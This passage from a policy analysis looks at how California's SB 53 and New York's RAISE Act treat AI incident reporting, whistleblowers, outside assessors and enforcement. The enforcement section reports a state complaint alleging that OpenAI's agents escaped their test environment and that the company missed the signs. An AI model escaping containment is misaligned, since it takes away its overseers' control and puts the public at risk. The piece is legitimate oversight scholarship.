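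The weakness is that developers choose what to promise. A company that wanted to be free to ignore reports could write that it "reviews reports as appropriate". New York leaves slightly less room for this, since the text from the New York State Legislature requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" incident response, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. If a developer later removes a specific promise and the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders would at least see the change.

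Both laws ban materially false or misleading statements, which could also help. If a company told its staff not to check for serious misuse and then announced that it knew of none, the statement might be literally true but misleading. The good-faith exception covers only reasonable statements, and a reassurance hardly seems reasonable if the company hasn't read the reports it received. The ban doesn't reach a company that ignores the report and makes no statement.

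### Employees and outside assessors

LawAI explains that California protects any employee who tells the authorities about a violation of SB 53, including a failure to report a critical safety incident, if they have reasonable cause to believe it occurred. An analyst who found the attackers' conversations and saw the company miss its deadline could therefore go to the attorney general.

Whistleblower protection is less certain when the company has avoided finding anything. If only actual knowledge starts the deadline, a manager who forbids a search may not have broken the reporting rule, so there may be no violation for an ordinary employee to disclose. Employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents have wider protection, because they can also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken any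 law.

Large developers must give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation, and must share the disclosures with officers and directors at least quarterly. If an analyst used the channel, it would be much harder for the company to claim later that nobody senior knew.

LawAI notes that California's rules leave out contractors and give evaluation companies no protection from retaliation, so the people who screen a developer's bounty submissions may be among the least protected. Retaliation carries a maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer, but an employee can also sue for damages. If the employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section,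 but New York's general employment law is broader than California's and covers contractors.

Outside assessors can find problems that a company's own staff would prefer not to find, if the company gives them access. California doesn't require developers to hire outside assessors, but a large developer must describe its approach to using them in its framework and state in its transparency reports how far they were involved.

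The Hugging Face investigation shows how much this depends on the terms of access. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. The investigators also agreed not to examine when the company knew about problems or whether it responded properly. A regulator would need those facts to work out when a reporting deadline began.

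### Confidential reports

Confidentiality may encourage reporting more than the fines do. Public-records exemptions in both states let a developer tell the state about an incident without telling its customers. Suppose a confidential report to the state costs the developer $5 million instead of $20 million, while public exposure of an ignored incident still costs $20 million. Under a constructive-knowledge rule, investigating an outside report then has an expected cost of $150,000, compared with $210,000 for ignoring it. Investigating becomes the cheaper choice even without any liability for preventable harm.

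A developer can't count on its report staying confidential. Officials may share it with other parts of government, and the exemptions cover records requests but not demands for documents in a lawsuit. California must also publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year from January 2027, and New York must do so from January 2028. Because there are so few large developers, readers may be able to guess which company an entry describes.

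### Filing with the state

The researcher can also file directly with the state, in California through the Cal OES portal. The filer has to explain why the incident qualifies, which someone alleging an attack could do but someone who has found an unexploited jailbreak would struggle to do.

A filing of this kind makes it riskier for a developer not to investigate a warning, because the developer no longer controls the only dated copy of it. A researcher who tells the developer about the filing may also get a faster reply.

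But officials don't have to review filings from the public, answer the researcher or pass the warning on to the company, so a report could sit unread in two inboxes. This discretion is understandable because anyone can submit a false claim, but it would be safer to require at least a quick check of any filing that alleges deaths or serious injuries.

Outside researchers also lack a protection that some employees have. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting dangers, but it doesn't mention outsiders who have signed a bounty programme's non-disclosure agreement. A court might refuse to enforce an agreement that kept a mass-casualty danger from the authorities, but a researcher who filed a report would risk the court enforcing it, and might lose access to the programme as well.

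### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no public record appeared to show a penalty under SB 53 for failing to report an incident. New York cannot impose one until its law takes effect in January.

The most specific public allegations under SB 53 concern safety frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported in February that The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had first accused OpenAI of breaking the law over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the group alleged in September at least three violations that year. OpenAI's published framework commits it to giving each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The company had not published tiers for three releases since May.

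OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. That answer seems incomplete, because the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. If California's attorney general pursued the allegation, the case would test whether the state can hold a company to a promise it wrote itself. The outcome would matter just as much for promises about reading outside reports.

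Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme by February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

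California's attorney general then sued OpenAI in November for nuisance and unfair competition. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their test environment, and that it obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general.

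The complaint is also the best current example of ignorance hurting a developer. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If a reporting deadline starts at discovery, that claim would delay it, but the state treats the claim as evidence of "alarming gaps" in the company's monitoring. No court has ruled on the allegations, but a developer's lawyers would now find it harder to advise that not knowing is safe.

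Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Few or no reports could mean that developers have had no reportable incidents, haven't looked for them, or have broken the law. Cal OES's first annual summary may show how many incidents it has reviewed, but it can't include incidents that nobody investigated.

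No published evidence appears to show a developer avoiding a jailbreak report to keep a deadline from starting. Such a decision would be hard to see from outside, and ordinary backlogs and unclear responsibilities can produce the same delay. Most open bounty programmes exclude jailbreaks, but developers have a simpler reason for this than avoiding deadlines, since jailbreaks are common and often have no discrete fix. Two developers have also taken steps that a company trying not to learn about jailbreaks would not have taken: OpenAI doubled its reward for biosafety jailbreaks while SB 53 was in force, and Anthropic promised to monitor its main submission channels around the clock.
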